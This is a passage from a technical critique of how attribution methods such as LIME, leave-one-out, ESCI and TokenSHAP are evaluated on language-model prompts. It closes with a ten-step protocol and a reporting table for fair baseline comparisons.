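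The measure of survival also has a weakness. The judging model has three labels, "implies", "contradicts" and "neither", but the calculation drops "neither". If the new biography doesn't mention a fact, the result depends on which of the other two labels is more probable, even if both are unlikely. This may be one reason why comprehensiveness stays above 0.5 for most methods on Llama, although Rezaee and colleagues attribute it to facts the model learned in training.

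Other measures change the ranking. With embedding similarity, the Llama gap is 0.301 for text-only LIME and 0.023 for ESCI. With log probabilities, string matching leads with 0.725, compared with 0.421 for text-only LIME and 0.124 for ESCI. String matching finds facts that share names or numbers with the answer, so the log-probability measure seems to favour methods that select text the answer copies. Rezaee and colleagues don't use this measure to compare methods that themselves use log probabilities, because the test would be circular. For the same reason, they used BERTScore in text-only LIME instead of embedding similarity, which was one of their tests.

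They also measured how often one method's top sentence was among another's two highest scores. The printed table gives 76% for probability-based LIME and leave-one-out, and 58% for ESCI and leave-one-out, but its rows and columns appear to be swapped. String matching gives every sentence either zero or the same positive score, so by the study's definition every sentence is among its two highest scores, and every other method should agree with it 100% of the time. The table instead shows string matching's top sentence almost always among the other methods' two highest scores. With the labels reversed, agreement with leave-one-out is 63% for LIME and 26% for ESCI. A random choice among 15 sentences would agree about 13% of the time.

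The comparison of model calls favours ESCI because LIME uses 1,000 calls for a prompt of about 15 sentences. At that rate, LIME's calls match ESCI's 20,000 training examples after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out needs only 16 calls for such a prompt, so it takes 1,250 prompts to reach the same number. Its gap is also slightly larger than ESCI's on Llama, and it achieves 83% of the gap of probability-based LIME with less than 2% of the calls.

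### A protocol for a fair baseline

Someone who wants to show that a new method improves on TokenSHAP or LIME has to separate the effect of the units from the effect of the scoring rule. The following steps do so:

1. **Fix the task first.** Choose the prompts, the model, the answers to explain and the unit boundaries before looking at any scores.
2. **Run every scoring rule on every kind of unit.** Use leave-one-out, LIME and a Shapley estimate on both words and groups. If grouped leave-one-out does as well as the new method, the improvement comes from the grouping.
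3. **Give each method the same number of calls.** Two budgets are better than one. With 150 calls, seven groups allow exact Shapley values, but LIME can't reliably fit 142 token scores. With 1,000 calls, it has a fairer chance.
4. **Use the same removal rule and value function for all of them.**
5. **Test deletion and sufficiency on equal numbers of words.** Subtract the result for random selections of the same kind of unit, and measure the change with a value function that no method used for scoring.
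6. **Insert one inert sentence and one active sentence.** Report how often each method ranks the active one higher.
7. **Include a rater that never runs the target model.** If it passes a test as easily as the other methods, that test is weak evidence of faithfulness.
8. **Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds,** including the splitting if a language model does it.
9. **Compare the methods prompt by prompt.** If the differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 prompts give their average a standard error of 0.02.
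10. **Keep human ratings separate.** Show people the competing explanations without labels, and include random scores on the same units.

A published comparison should also state the settings that can change the result:

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature, reasoning effort and number of answers per prompt |
| Units | Splitting method, average number and length, and how to join the remaining pieces |
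| Removal | Deletion or replacement, and the model that writes any replacements |
| Value function | Formula, embedding or judging model, and the output it compares |
| Coalitions | Number, sampling distribution, sampling ratio, and whether the empty prompt is among them |
| LIME | Kernel formula and width, penalty, number of samples and limit on reported words |
| Scores | Raw values, the normalisation formula, and how token scores become group scores |
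| Cost | Model calls, tokens read and written, calls at the same time, and the cost of splitting |
| Exclusions | Every filter, with the number of prompts before and after it |

Publishing the altered prompts and the model's responses lets other people recompute the scores with a different value function without paying for new model calls.
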